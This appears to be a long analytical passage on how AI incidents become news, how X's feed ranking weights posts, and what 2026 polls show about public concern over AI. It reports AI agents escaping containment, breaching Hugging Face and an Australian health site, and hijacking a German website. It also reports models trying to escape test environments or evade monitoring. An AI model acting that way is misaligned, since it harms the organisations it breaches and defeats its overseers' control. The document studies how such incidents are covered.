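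Official action also kept the Hugging Face story in the news. The FBI became involved, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), and by late August Alabama had opened an investigation. In early December, the OECD monitor listed a report that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. But officials follow the news too, so heavy coverage may have led to some of the investigations that then produced more coverage. News of the spying campaign also spread around the world within two days, which left little time for a government response to have caused the coverage.

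Long delays didn't prevent coverage, and in Australia the delay became part of the story. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) and an ABC News wire story, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), both emphasised how long OpenAI had taken. The public heard about the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI's team had recorded it by day 54 at the latest, but the company didn't email the Australian agency until day 83. Albanese therefore had good reason to complain, although his own government was largely responsible for the final two weeks of delay.

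Anthropic disclosed the spying campaign about two months after detecting it, but none of the first 31 headlines in the OECD's list mentions the delay. Anthropic had an obvious reason to wait, since it was investigating an attack by a foreign state. No prime minister complained about the wait either, and delays seem to become news when somebody important objects to them.

### Being first, or joining a story already running

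Three of the four incidents were described as the first of their kind. Anthropic called the spying campaign the first reported case of "AI-orchestrated cyber espionage", and SiliconANGLE repeated the phrase the same day in its headline, *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’ campaign using Claude* (2025). OpenAI described its incident as unprecedented, and the Medicare breach was the first such case in Australia. The BBC was more careful, writing that Anthropic "claims" Chinese spies had used its technology.

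The Associated Press introduced the Philadelphia tip as the latest example of AI models acting in unintended ways. By October, reporters were already covering the Hugging Face hack and the disclosures that followed, and they could add smaller incidents to that story. Continuing a story already in the news is one of Galtung and Ruge's news values. If the same tip had come to light a year earlier, it might well have received only local coverage.

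New facts about the Hugging Face hack also kept coming out. Scimex, which supplies journalists with comments from scientists, had expert reactions ready within two days of OpenAI's statement (Scimex, 2026). By 24 July, AI executives were demanding that OpenAI explain which models were involved and why they had chosen Hugging Face. In early August, the focus had moved to the damage to OpenAI, as in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026). METR's figure of 700 agents came out the same month. Because OpenAI had disclosed little at the start, each later detail could be a story of its own. The scandal might have been shorter if OpenAI had published a full account on 21 July, though that account would also have included the 700 agents.

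### When a release is itself the danger

The line between a release and an incident isn't always clear. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 was an ordinary release. But in June 2026 the American government asked OpenAI to limit another model to approved users, and the OECD recorded this as a hazard in its monitor, under the title *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026).

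One article under that entry, from the Brazilian site UOL, told readers they couldn't yet use ChatGPT's powerful new AI and blamed President Trump. The headline treats the model as something desirable that a politician has taken away. The monitor labels the event as a whole a hazard, but notes that this article describes no harm and no plausible immediate harm.

The restriction also added two things that launch stories usually lack: conflict with a government and a product that most people couldn't try. The restriction came soon after officials forced Anthropic to take its Claude Mythos models offline. For both companies, the government's fear of the models became at least as newsworthy as what the models could do for customers.

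### Incidents that never became public

These cases are unusual because they all eventually became public. Mills reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that AI companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in September 2026, many of which were not public. In these episodes, models had escaped test environments, hijacked websites or tried to avoid monitoring.

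The number may be less alarming than it sounds. Most of the episodes weren't known to have caused any harm outside the companies. Some came from tests in which researchers tried to provoke bad behaviour, and others were failed attempts. The companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a low rate still produces a large total. If a model misbehaved in 4% of 500,000 tests, the company would have 20,000 episodes to look through. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of one kind of test, but the task couldn't be completed without escaping.

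Even so, a few of the tens of thousands of unpublished episodes could be serious, and outsiders can't tell which. The Medicare breach went unpublished for three months. During that time, hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known that it mattered more than a model's failed attempt to get around a monitor.

Companies share some incidents with regulators or each other but not with the public. In September, OpenAI filed an incident report with European regulators about agents that had taken over a German website earlier in the year (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information about certain threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Future of Life Institute, 2025). This sharing can help companies fix problems, but it gives reporters nothing to write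 about.

Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has limits and that American lawmakers should extend existing transparency laws to cover such incidents. OpenAI did begin to disclose more. On 16 September it disclosed six further incidents and introduced a new internal reporting process, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. The public therefore heard about many more incidents that month, but some had happened much earlier, so anyone who dated them by their headlines would conclude that AI agents had suddenly started to misbehave in September.

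### The danger of studying only famous cases

Famous cases are easy to find and well documented, so people tend to use them to explain what makes news. But a feature common among famous cases may be just as common among obscure ones.

Looking only at incidents that became major news can't show whether a company's fame gets its incidents covered, without knowing how many incidents famous companies were responsible for overall. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 incidents become major news, and 18 of those 20 involve a famous company. If famous companies were responsible for only 100 of the 1,000 incidents, their incidents would have an 18% chance of becoming major news, compared with about 0.2% for everyone else's, so fame would matter. If they were responsible for 900, the chance would be 2% for both groups, and fame would make no difference.

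The four incidents here all involve Anthropic or OpenAI and were chosen because they had been in the news. They can show that a story doesn't need serious harm or a named victim to get coverage, but not how much either one raises the odds of coverage.

The databases also include less famous cases. On 5 December 2026, the OECD monitor listed the case of an 81-year-old man in Taiwan whom a scammer had tried to deceive with AI-generated photographs. Bank staff and the police intervened before he lost any money. As far as is known, the false tip in Philadelphia brought no one as close to personal harm. The Taiwan case had a clear victim and a happy ending, but it didn't involve a well-known AI company or anything new.

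Incidents disclosed in batches offer a better way to study why some get more coverage than others. When OpenAI publishes six incidents on one day, they share a company, a date and a source, so differences in coverage must come from something else. A researcher could record each incident's features before looking up how many stories it got. Anthropic's October report would allow the same comparison. But the company chooses which incidents to include and how much to say about each, so this method would miss anything the company left out.

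## How social platforms select and spread AI stories

Many people now come across news in feeds ranked by software. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, 54% of Americans had used social media or video sites for news in the previous week, compared with 50% for television and 48% for news websites and apps. Much of that news still comes from newspapers and broadcasters, but the platform selects which of their stories each person sees.

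### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

On Facebook, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, several machine-learning models select and rank what appears, and they change frequently. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its default feed, "For You". When someone opens the app, the system works roughly like this:

1. It gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the person follows, and others come from strangers whose posts resemble things the person has reacted to before.
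2. It removes duplicates, old posts and anything from blocked accounts.
3. A model predicts how likely this person is to like each post, reply to it, share it, report it and so on.
4. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results: score = Σ (weight × probability of the action).
5. It lowers the scores of strangers' posts and of repeated posts by one author, then picks the top 50. After a check for spam and banned content, about 35 appear.

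The outline comes from the company's own documentation as of May (X, 2026). The numbers come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide whose writer used AI to read the larger code release in August.

White's wire editor in 1949 chose one set of stories for all his readers, whereas X's system selects posts for each user, mainly by predicting how that user will react. The May documentation lists 15 predicted actions, none of which directly measures whether a post is true or important. The wire editor also had to fit his stories into limited space, but X's model scores each post independently of the others, and the system then thins out posts that are too similar.

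Two invented posts about AI might score as follows for the same person under four of the August weights. The first calmly explains a new model, and the second says the model will wipe out office jobs.

| Predicted action | Weight | Calm post: chance | Calm post: points | Alarming post: chance | Alarming post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 6% | 0.030 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 0.010 | 1.5% | 0.075 |
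| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.1% | −0.043 |
| **Total** | | | **0.017** | | **0.087** |

The alarming post scores much higher than the calm one, although this person is only half as likely to like it. But if the chance of this person marking it "not interested" rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, its score would fall almost to zero and the calm post would rank higher. So provoking replies can raise a post's ranking, as long as the post doesn't also make people want less of the subject.

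The weights apply to predicted reactions, not to reactions that have already happened. In August a report had a weight of −234. The model predicts a tiny chance of a report for most posts, and the large weight lets that chance affect a post's score. Some users wrongly concluded from the weight that one report cancels 468 likes.

X often changes the weights its algorithm gives to user reactions. According to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, the 2023 code made a predicted reply worth 27 retweets and a like worth half a retweet, so a reply counted for 54 likes. By August 2026, a reply counted for ten likes. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the early December release by a user named Mick, puts the weight of "not interested" at −55.72 and that of a like at 0.708. The raw penalty for "not interested" is heavier than before, as Mick says, but measured in likes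 it has shrunk from about 86 in August to about 79.

### What early reactions do

The scoring formula does not include a post's existing like count, but early reactions still affect how many people see the post. When someone reposts a story, it becomes a candidate for their followers' feeds, and those followers may repost it too. Each reaction is also added to the user's history, which the model uses for later predictions. Someone who argues with a post about AI and jobs will probably be shown more posts on the subject.

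In the August code, the system could lift one post from an account with fewer than 1,000 followers to about fifteenth place in a feed, if the post had fewer than 1,000 impressions. If a nurse with 300 followers described the invented hospital agent that marked patient calls as done, a few strangers might see her post. It would spread further only if the model predicted that people would react to it, and the model may not predict much reaction to a dry account of a software log.

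Some of the December changes work against provocative posts. X now labels posts that appear to push people into replying, sharing or clicking, and according to its description, predicted replies to a post with the reply label don't count. Mick couldn't confirm that this is in force, because one of the switches isn't in the public code. X has also built a 70% cut, currently off, for strangers' posts that get more than seven reposts per 100 likes or far more link clicks than usual, a signal it calls "negativity". If X turned the cut on, it might apply to news reports as well as rage bait, since people often click on or repost a grim story without liking it.

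### What X has not disclosed

In January 2026, X published a version of its algorithm's code that researchers called redacted, according to *Researchers label recent X algorithm release as a redacted version* (Çelebi, 2026). The August release was 10 to 15 times larger and included the weights, according to a TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began letting frequent posters download a file that lists any labels it has put on their accounts or posts. A newsroom that suspected X of hiding its AI coverage could start by checking that file.

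The August code is still missing important pieces. *What's missing*, an unsigned guide to the code, lists among them the trained numbers inside the live prediction model, the instructions for the AI that classifies posts, the advertising auction and several cutoffs. X does supply a small trained model that outsiders can run. But without the live one, nobody outside the company can calculate the probabilities that go into the public formula, so they can't work out what score a particular post about AI received.

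Readers on Slashdot raised a more basic doubt about whether the public code is the code X actually runs. In July Elon Musk promised to publish everything after a security review and to invite outsiders to compare the published code with the running code, according to TechNews' Taiwanese report *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). That comparison would be more useful than another code release.

### What research finds about posts that spread

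The best-designed study of headlines, *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023), is not about AI. It analysed about 105,000 headline variations that the website Upworthy tested between 2013 and 2015, which drew 5.7 million clicks from 370 million impressions. Upworthy wrote several headlines for each story and showed them to different visitors at random, so differences in clicks came from the headline and not the story. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. This is a small effect, because visitors clicked only about 1.5% of the time, so the increase amounts to roughly 35 extra clicks per 100,000 impressions.

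Among negative words in the Upworthy data, those expressing sadness raised clicks and those expressing fear slightly lowered them. This offers little support for the claim that headlines about extinction win clicks, though Upworthy was known for uplifting stories and its visitors may have been unusual.

Studies of what people share have found larger effects than studies of what they click, but their results conflict more. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady and colleagues, 2017) examined 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more retweets. The study was observational, so angrier subjects or more popular authors could explain part of the difference. *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (Burton, Cruz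 and Hahn, 2021) applied the same approach to other collections of tweets and found inconsistent results. It also showed that the approach could lend support to the absurd theory that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z.

Researchers audit ranking algorithms to test whether the platform itself adds to the anger. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for 806 users in early 2023 with those the same users would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political posts to the chronological ones.

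Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a newer audit, which looked at personal values. Researchers surveyed 715 X users on a standard scale of 19 values, from humility to hedonism, and then examined two of each user's feeds, the feed of accounts they follow and the ranked feed. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the ranked feed. The first author, Ziv Epstein, attributes this to people engaging more with what they disagree with, which the platform treats as interest. Some of the gap may arise because the ranked feed includes posts from strangers, while people tend to follow accounts they agree with.

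These findings apply to AI only by analogy. A boast about replacing illustrators would probably reach many illustrators who hate it, because they reply. But much AI news provokes no moral argument, and a technical account of an AI agent that misbehaved may spread more like a science story than like a tweet about guns.

In *Public perception of generative AI on Twitter*, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024) sorted about three million tweets about generative AI by the user's occupation. People in most occupations were positive about the technology on balance. Illustrators were the clear exception, mainly because companies had used artists' work to build the models. The tweets end in early 2023, and people who tweet about AI are not a representative sample of the public. The study also measures what people wrote, not which posts Twitter showed its users.

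### Matt Shumer's essay on AI and jobs

On 10 February 2026, Matt Shumer posted a 5,000-word essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening". Shumer runs OthersideAI, which makes an AI writing assistant, and invests in AI companies. The version that Fortune republished the next morning, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), compares the moment to February 2020, when most people thought the talk of a new virus was overblown.

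Shumer's post had more than 20 million views within 24 hours and 65 million after about two days, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. By Thursday morning it had 73 million views on X, according to QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026). It later passed 80 million. The conservative commentator Matt Walsh shared it, and Megan McArdle of the Washington Post wrote about it, according to vibecodehq's *Matt Shumer's 'Something Big Is Happening' Went Viral*. Shumer then appeared on the business channel CNBC.

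Most of the views came after the first day, when Fortune had already published the essay, so press coverage may have sent people to the post as much as the post prompted the coverage. Outsiders can't reconstruct X's part in this because the code it had published by then did not include the weights. Traditional media still had a role in selecting the story. Editors at Fortune and producers at CNBC decided that the essay deserved a second audience, and by then its popularity on X was itself news.

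The message also softened as it spread. According to Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*, Shumer said on CNBC that his "core message" was that workers should start using and experimenting with AI. That advice is milder than his comparison with a pandemic suggests, and it suits his interests as someone who sells an AI product. In *AI Industry's Big Flaw*, Brown likewise reads the essay as a call for people outside the industry to adopt AI more urgently.

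Critics of Matt Shumer's essay *Something Big Is Happening* mostly accepted that AI was improving fast but disputed what would follow. Shumer describes telling an AI in plain English what to build, leaving for hours and coming back to finished work. He also cites measurements by METR, an evaluation group, of how long a task AI can complete alone, and says this length doubles every four to seven months. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objects that the evidence is almost entirely personal. He also thinks the comparison with Covid fails because AI, unlike a virus, has to get past company purchasing, regulation and legal liability concerns before it replaces anyone. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but …*, agree that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed but call the essay's tone irresponsible. Fortune published their reply nine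 days after it republished the essay.

Shumer's claim about speed has held up well. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. However, the tasks measured are mostly software tasks, and the figure doesn't settle the argument over jobs, which depends on how quickly employers reorganise work around systems that can do it. Pavón's point about institutions is a good reason to expect a delay, but it is less useful for predicting how many jobs will eventually go.

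### What a view count measures

Several writers treated the essay's view count as a count of people or downloads. SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* calculated that 72 million views amounted to more than a third of X's users. Pavón wrote that people had read the essay over 70 million times, and Lanos, in *Something Big Is Happening*, described the views as 80 million downloads.

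X's help page on view counts has defined a view as a logged-in user seeing the post anywhere on the platform. The author's own views count, and a person who sees the post on a laptop and again on a phone counts twice. A post that keeps returning to people's feeds because others quote it can therefore collect several views from the same person.

The essay takes about 20 minutes to read. Suppose the 80 million views came from 40 million people, one in ten of them opened the essay, and a quarter of those finished it. Then a million people would have read it to the end. These proportions are invented, and the true number could be several times higher or lower, but each step lowers the total, and the view counter doesn't track any of them. The technology writer Om Malik guaranteed in *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (om.co, 2026) that very few people had read the whole essay, and admitted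 that he had started and stopped a dozen times himself.

The view count doesn't show how many people the essay persuaded. Some readers already agreed with Shumer, and others finished the essay to attack it. Their mocking quotations would have raised the view count just as praise did. Likes don't measure belief any better, and the essay got only tens of thousands of them, compared with tens of millions of views. To find out whether the essay changed minds, a researcher would have needed to ask people about AI and jobs before and after they saw it, and to ask the same questions of similar people who never saw it.

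The view count can also understate an essay's influence. It didn't include people who read Shumer's essay in Fortune, watched him on CNBC or heard a summary from a relative. Some of them may have paid closer attention than the millions who scrolled past the post on X.

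## What polls find about public concern over AI

Polls measure how worried people are about AI, which views and likes don't. American pollsters asked about AI often in 2026 and consistently found more people negative about it than positive. How fast concern has grown is less clear, because answers to Pew Research Center's long-running question have barely moved since 2023, while Gallup recorded a sharp rise in the past year.

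### Five surveys in 2026

Roser (2026) distrusted any single question wording, so he compared five recent American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the research site Our World in Data. He left out opt-in polls. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but the figure was 3% when Pew put the same question to its probability panel.

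The table below combines three surveys from his comparison, by Quinnipiac University, Gallup and Pew, with two others from early 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, Pew's February survey, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* describes the other.

| Pollster and dates in 2026 | Adults | What people judged | Negative | Positive | In between |
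|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119 | AI's impact on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 31% |
| Annenberg, 17 February–20 March | 1,330 | AI's impact on the United States over 10 years | 42% | 17% | 32% |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | Whether AI will do more harm or more good | 55% | 34% | – |
| Gallup, 4–11 May | 3,270 | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 52% |
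| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Whether more AI in daily life makes them feel concerned or excited | 52% | 9% | 37% |

The same pattern appears in the remaining two surveys in Roser's comparison, a later Annenberg survey and an October Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

The direction of opinion and the shortage of enthusiasts are consistent across questions, but the share of people with a negative view varies. Most Americans take a negative view of AI in two rows of the table, but not in the other three. In Gallup's survey, more than half the public chose the answer in between. In Quinnipiac's, 89% of the sample chose one of two answers, which suggests that people with mixed feelings had to pick a side, and about a third of the public chose the one in favour of AI.

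The negative lean in public opinion is clearer now than it was in earlier surveys. GovAI's 2025 review of those surveys, *What does the public think about AI*, found mixed evidence on whether people were more positive or negative, and concluded only that expectations "may lean somewhat towards concern".

### Concern since 2021

Measuring a trend requires comparing answers to the same question from the same pollster. Comparing Gallup's 31% for 2025 with Pew's 52% for 2026 would give a false increase of 21 points.

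Pew has the longest series of this kind. It asks whether the growing use of AI in everyday life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Half the sample sees the first two answers in reverse order. The table gives the results in per cent, from McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The last four columns show the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited.

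| Survey | More excited | Equally both | More concerned | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18 | 45 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 15 | 46 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 10 | 36 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 11 | 38 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 10 | 38 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 9 | 37 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

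Nearly all of the overall rise came between December 2022 and the following summer, when the total jumped 14 points. It has moved by no more than two points since. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for the 2026 survey, so a two-point change between surveys of that size could easily be chance. The 2021 question opened with a short definition of AI programs, which Pew later dropped. The change probably made little difference, since concern was almost identical in 2021 and 2022.

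Concern about AI jumped between two surveys, the first of which began twelve days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. News coverage of AI then rose about tenfold and mentioned danger more often. Personal experience is unlikely to explain the whole jump, because in 2023 only 18% of American adults told Pew they had ever used ChatGPT. Concern also rose at least as much among people over 50 as among younger adults, and older people use chatbots less. Coverage is therefore a plausible cause, but ChatGPT, the increased coverage and scientists' warnings all arrived within the same few months, and a national average can't separate their effects.

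Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on its surveys with Bentley University, reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in May 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose to 31% in 2025 and slipped to 27% in 2026, still above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Jobs were the only one of these topics on which opinion was more negative in 2026 than in any of the previous three years. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years was 75% in both 2023 and 2024, 73% in 2025 and 79% in 2026.

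The 2026 fall in Gallup's figures is therefore real, but it mostly returns opinion to where it stood three years earlier. It would look like a collapse to anyone who saw only the last two surveys. Pew's totals follow the same pattern over those years, down two points and then up two, but the changes are too small to notice without Gallup's figures for comparison. The two questions may measure different things. Gallup asks people to judge what AI does, and a person might decide that AI has done less damage than they expected while still feeling uneasy about how much of it there is.

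Pew surveyed another 5,273 people on 12–18 October, a few weeks after the extinction warnings of September. Park (2026) reports in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* that more Americans now worry that AI is moving too fast. Expectations that AI will harm the environment and schools rose sharply, and young adults drove the increase.

### The turn among young adults

Overall concern in Pew's series has been flat since 2023, but two age groups have moved in opposite directions. Concern among people under 30 rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, the first time it reached a majority. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%. Both changes are too large to be explained by chance, even with the smaller samples for single age groups.

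Gallup found the same shift with a different question and panel. The share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, so young people began to view AI more negatively a year before the country as a whole. From 2025 to 2026, the share of this age group with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29% to 41%.

Work is the obvious explanation for young adults' concern about AI. In 2024, 61% of under-30s told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, rising to 73% by 2026. When Gallup asked about the next ten years, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a single year, while the share of young adults expecting AI to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

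But fear for jobs can't fully explain public concern. Among people aged 50 to 64 in Pew's surveys, the share expecting fewer jobs rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, over the same two years that their general concern fell by nine points. McClain and Park note that young adults also largely expect AI to make creativity and human connection harder to come by, and that they are as likely to think chatbots hurt their own creativity as help it.

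In Pew's February survey, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those over 50. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes Gallup results from 37 countries, where people who used AI more tended to trust it more and feel better about it. Younger people can still be more worried overall, even if users worry less than non-users in every age group. Suppose 60% of young people use chatbots, and 45% of the users and 70% of the non-users are worried. Then 55% of all young people are worried. If only 30% of older people use chatbots, and 35% of the users and 55% of the non-users are worried, then 49% of all older people are worried.

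The link between using AI and trusting it does not show that use increases trust. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told 404 Media that causality was the biggest open question, since people who already trust AI may be more willing to use it. American figures give little support to the idea that familiarity reduces concern. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of US adults using chatbots rose from 33% to 49% (Pew changed the question slightly), but concern did not fall.

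### Worry about society and worry about oneself

Americans are more likely to expect AI to be bad for society than for them personally. In a February Pew poll, 40% said AI would be bad for society and 16% said it would be good. Asked about their own lives, 31% expected AI to be bad for them and 23% expected it to be good. The gap is wider for employment. Gallup found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs nationally, while 41% of workers told the Annenberg Public Policy Center they were somewhat or very worried about losing work or hours to AI.

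People are even less negative about their own use of chatbots. Among all adults in Pew's February survey, including the half who don't use chatbots, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. For relationships, the figures were 6% and 7%, and most users saw no effect.

This gap is roughly what one would expect if people judged their own lives from experience and the country's prospects from the news, but it doesn't prove that they do. People also tend to think misfortune will happen to somebody else, and they would probably give similarly lopsided answers about crime or the economy. And because the questions in these surveys cover the next 10 or 20 years, someone who finds ChatGPT useful today can reasonably fear what comes later.

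### Party and sex

For several years Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. By June 2025 the difference had disappeared, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*. A year later the shares were 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats, according to Roser, who uses the same June 2026 survey as for the trend above.

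Answers to Pew's question about government shifted more. Between 2024 and February 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. President Trump returned to office between the two surveys, so part of this shift must be about who runs the government. But part of it seems to be about AI, because the parties also diverged on AI companies, whose leadership no election had changed. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats distrusted the companies. By 2026, the figures were 53% and 65%.

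AI is still a less partisan subject than most. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, AI regulation had the smallest gap between the parties, though it was still 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. A September poll by AP-NORC, the polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

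Men and women also differ in their views of AI's impact, and Gottfried and colleagues devote a chapter of their June 2026 Pew report to this gap.

### Pace and regulation

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a February Pew poll, 63% said it was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults a similar question on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

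The two headline figures are nearly the same, but they don't show that opinion was unchanged from February to September, because the polls offered different answer options. Pew offered "not sure", and 16% chose it. Pew researcher Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours that Pew includes that option deliberately because AI isn't on most people's minds, and that the share choosing it reaches the low twenties per cent on some questions. If AP-NORC had offered it too, fewer of its respondents might have said "too fast". Pew's October survey, which found a rise, is the better guide to whether opinion changed.

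In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. An opt-in poll by YouGov (2026) around the start of June had found 71% and 66%, a gap of 5 points. The gap may have widened over the summer, but comparing two pollsters with different panels can't establish that.

People who think AI is moving too fast mostly want the government to act. In the Annenberg survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) chose "too little". So did 43% of the small group who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, which suggests that support for regulation doesn't come only from people who dislike AI.

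In an AP-NORC poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal for the government, and about as many said this of protecting workers. Respondents did not rate every goal this highly. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. The weaker support for competing with China is awkward for President Trump, who has opposed a slowdown on the grounds that China would gain. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of how he was handling AI.

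Many people who want AI regulation must doubt that the government would do it well, since two-thirds told Pew they had little or no confidence in its ability. A respondent who says the government has done "too little" may want a particular law, or may only be expressing general dissatisfaction with Washington. Opposition to data centres is more concrete. Annenberg found that 49% opposed new ones in their own area and 21% supported them.

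### The public and AI experts

In April 2025, Pew published a comparison of the views of the public and AI experts, based on surveys from 2024. Only 17% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts (The Next Web, 2026).

Experts know much more than the public about what AI systems can do, but knowing how a model works is less help in predicting whether employers will use it to replace people, or who will get the money. Experts have also chosen to spend their careers on AI, which people who thought it would do harm would be less likely to do, and many of them stand to gain if it succeeds. A gap like this may therefore not be a measure of public ignorance that the news could correct by reporting more of what experts think, as some people believe. The survey is two years old and came before AI agents began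 breaking into other organisations' computers, so experts may have changed their minds since.

Medicine is the clear exception to public pessimism about AI in two independent surveys. In Pew's 2024 survey, 44% expected AI to improve medical care, compared with 24% for education and 23% for jobs. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected a positive effect on medical research, compared with 19% for the economy and 5% for relations with China. The gap between 56% of experts and 17% of the public may overstate their disagreement if, when asked about AI, experts think first of drug discovery and the public thinks first of layoffs.

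### Other countries

Americans are more negative about AI than people in most countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), its fifth annual survey, covered 32 countries and found that excitement and nervousness were nearly equal worldwide, with many people feeling both. In the United States, 35% said AI's effect on society today was negative and 10% said it was positive, while most called it mixed. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* adds that Americans were the most likely to think AI would make their country's economy worse. People in Canada, Britain and Australia were also more nervous and less excited than most.

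Gallup and Microsoft surveyed 37 countries for a study that will eventually cover 140. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that people with positive feelings about AI outnumbered those with negative ones in 34 of the 37, all except the United States, Egypt and Palestine. The Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta also ranked near the top for worry, and Diego-Rosell told 404 Media that worrying about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". Egypt and Palestine don't fit that description well, but he suggested that where people already live with a lot of worry and stress, some of it may affect how they react to AI.

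People can feel positive about AI without being confident about its effect on jobs. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on a separate Pew survey, also in 37 countries. Hope and worry can also grow together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who felt nervous about the products rose to 52%.

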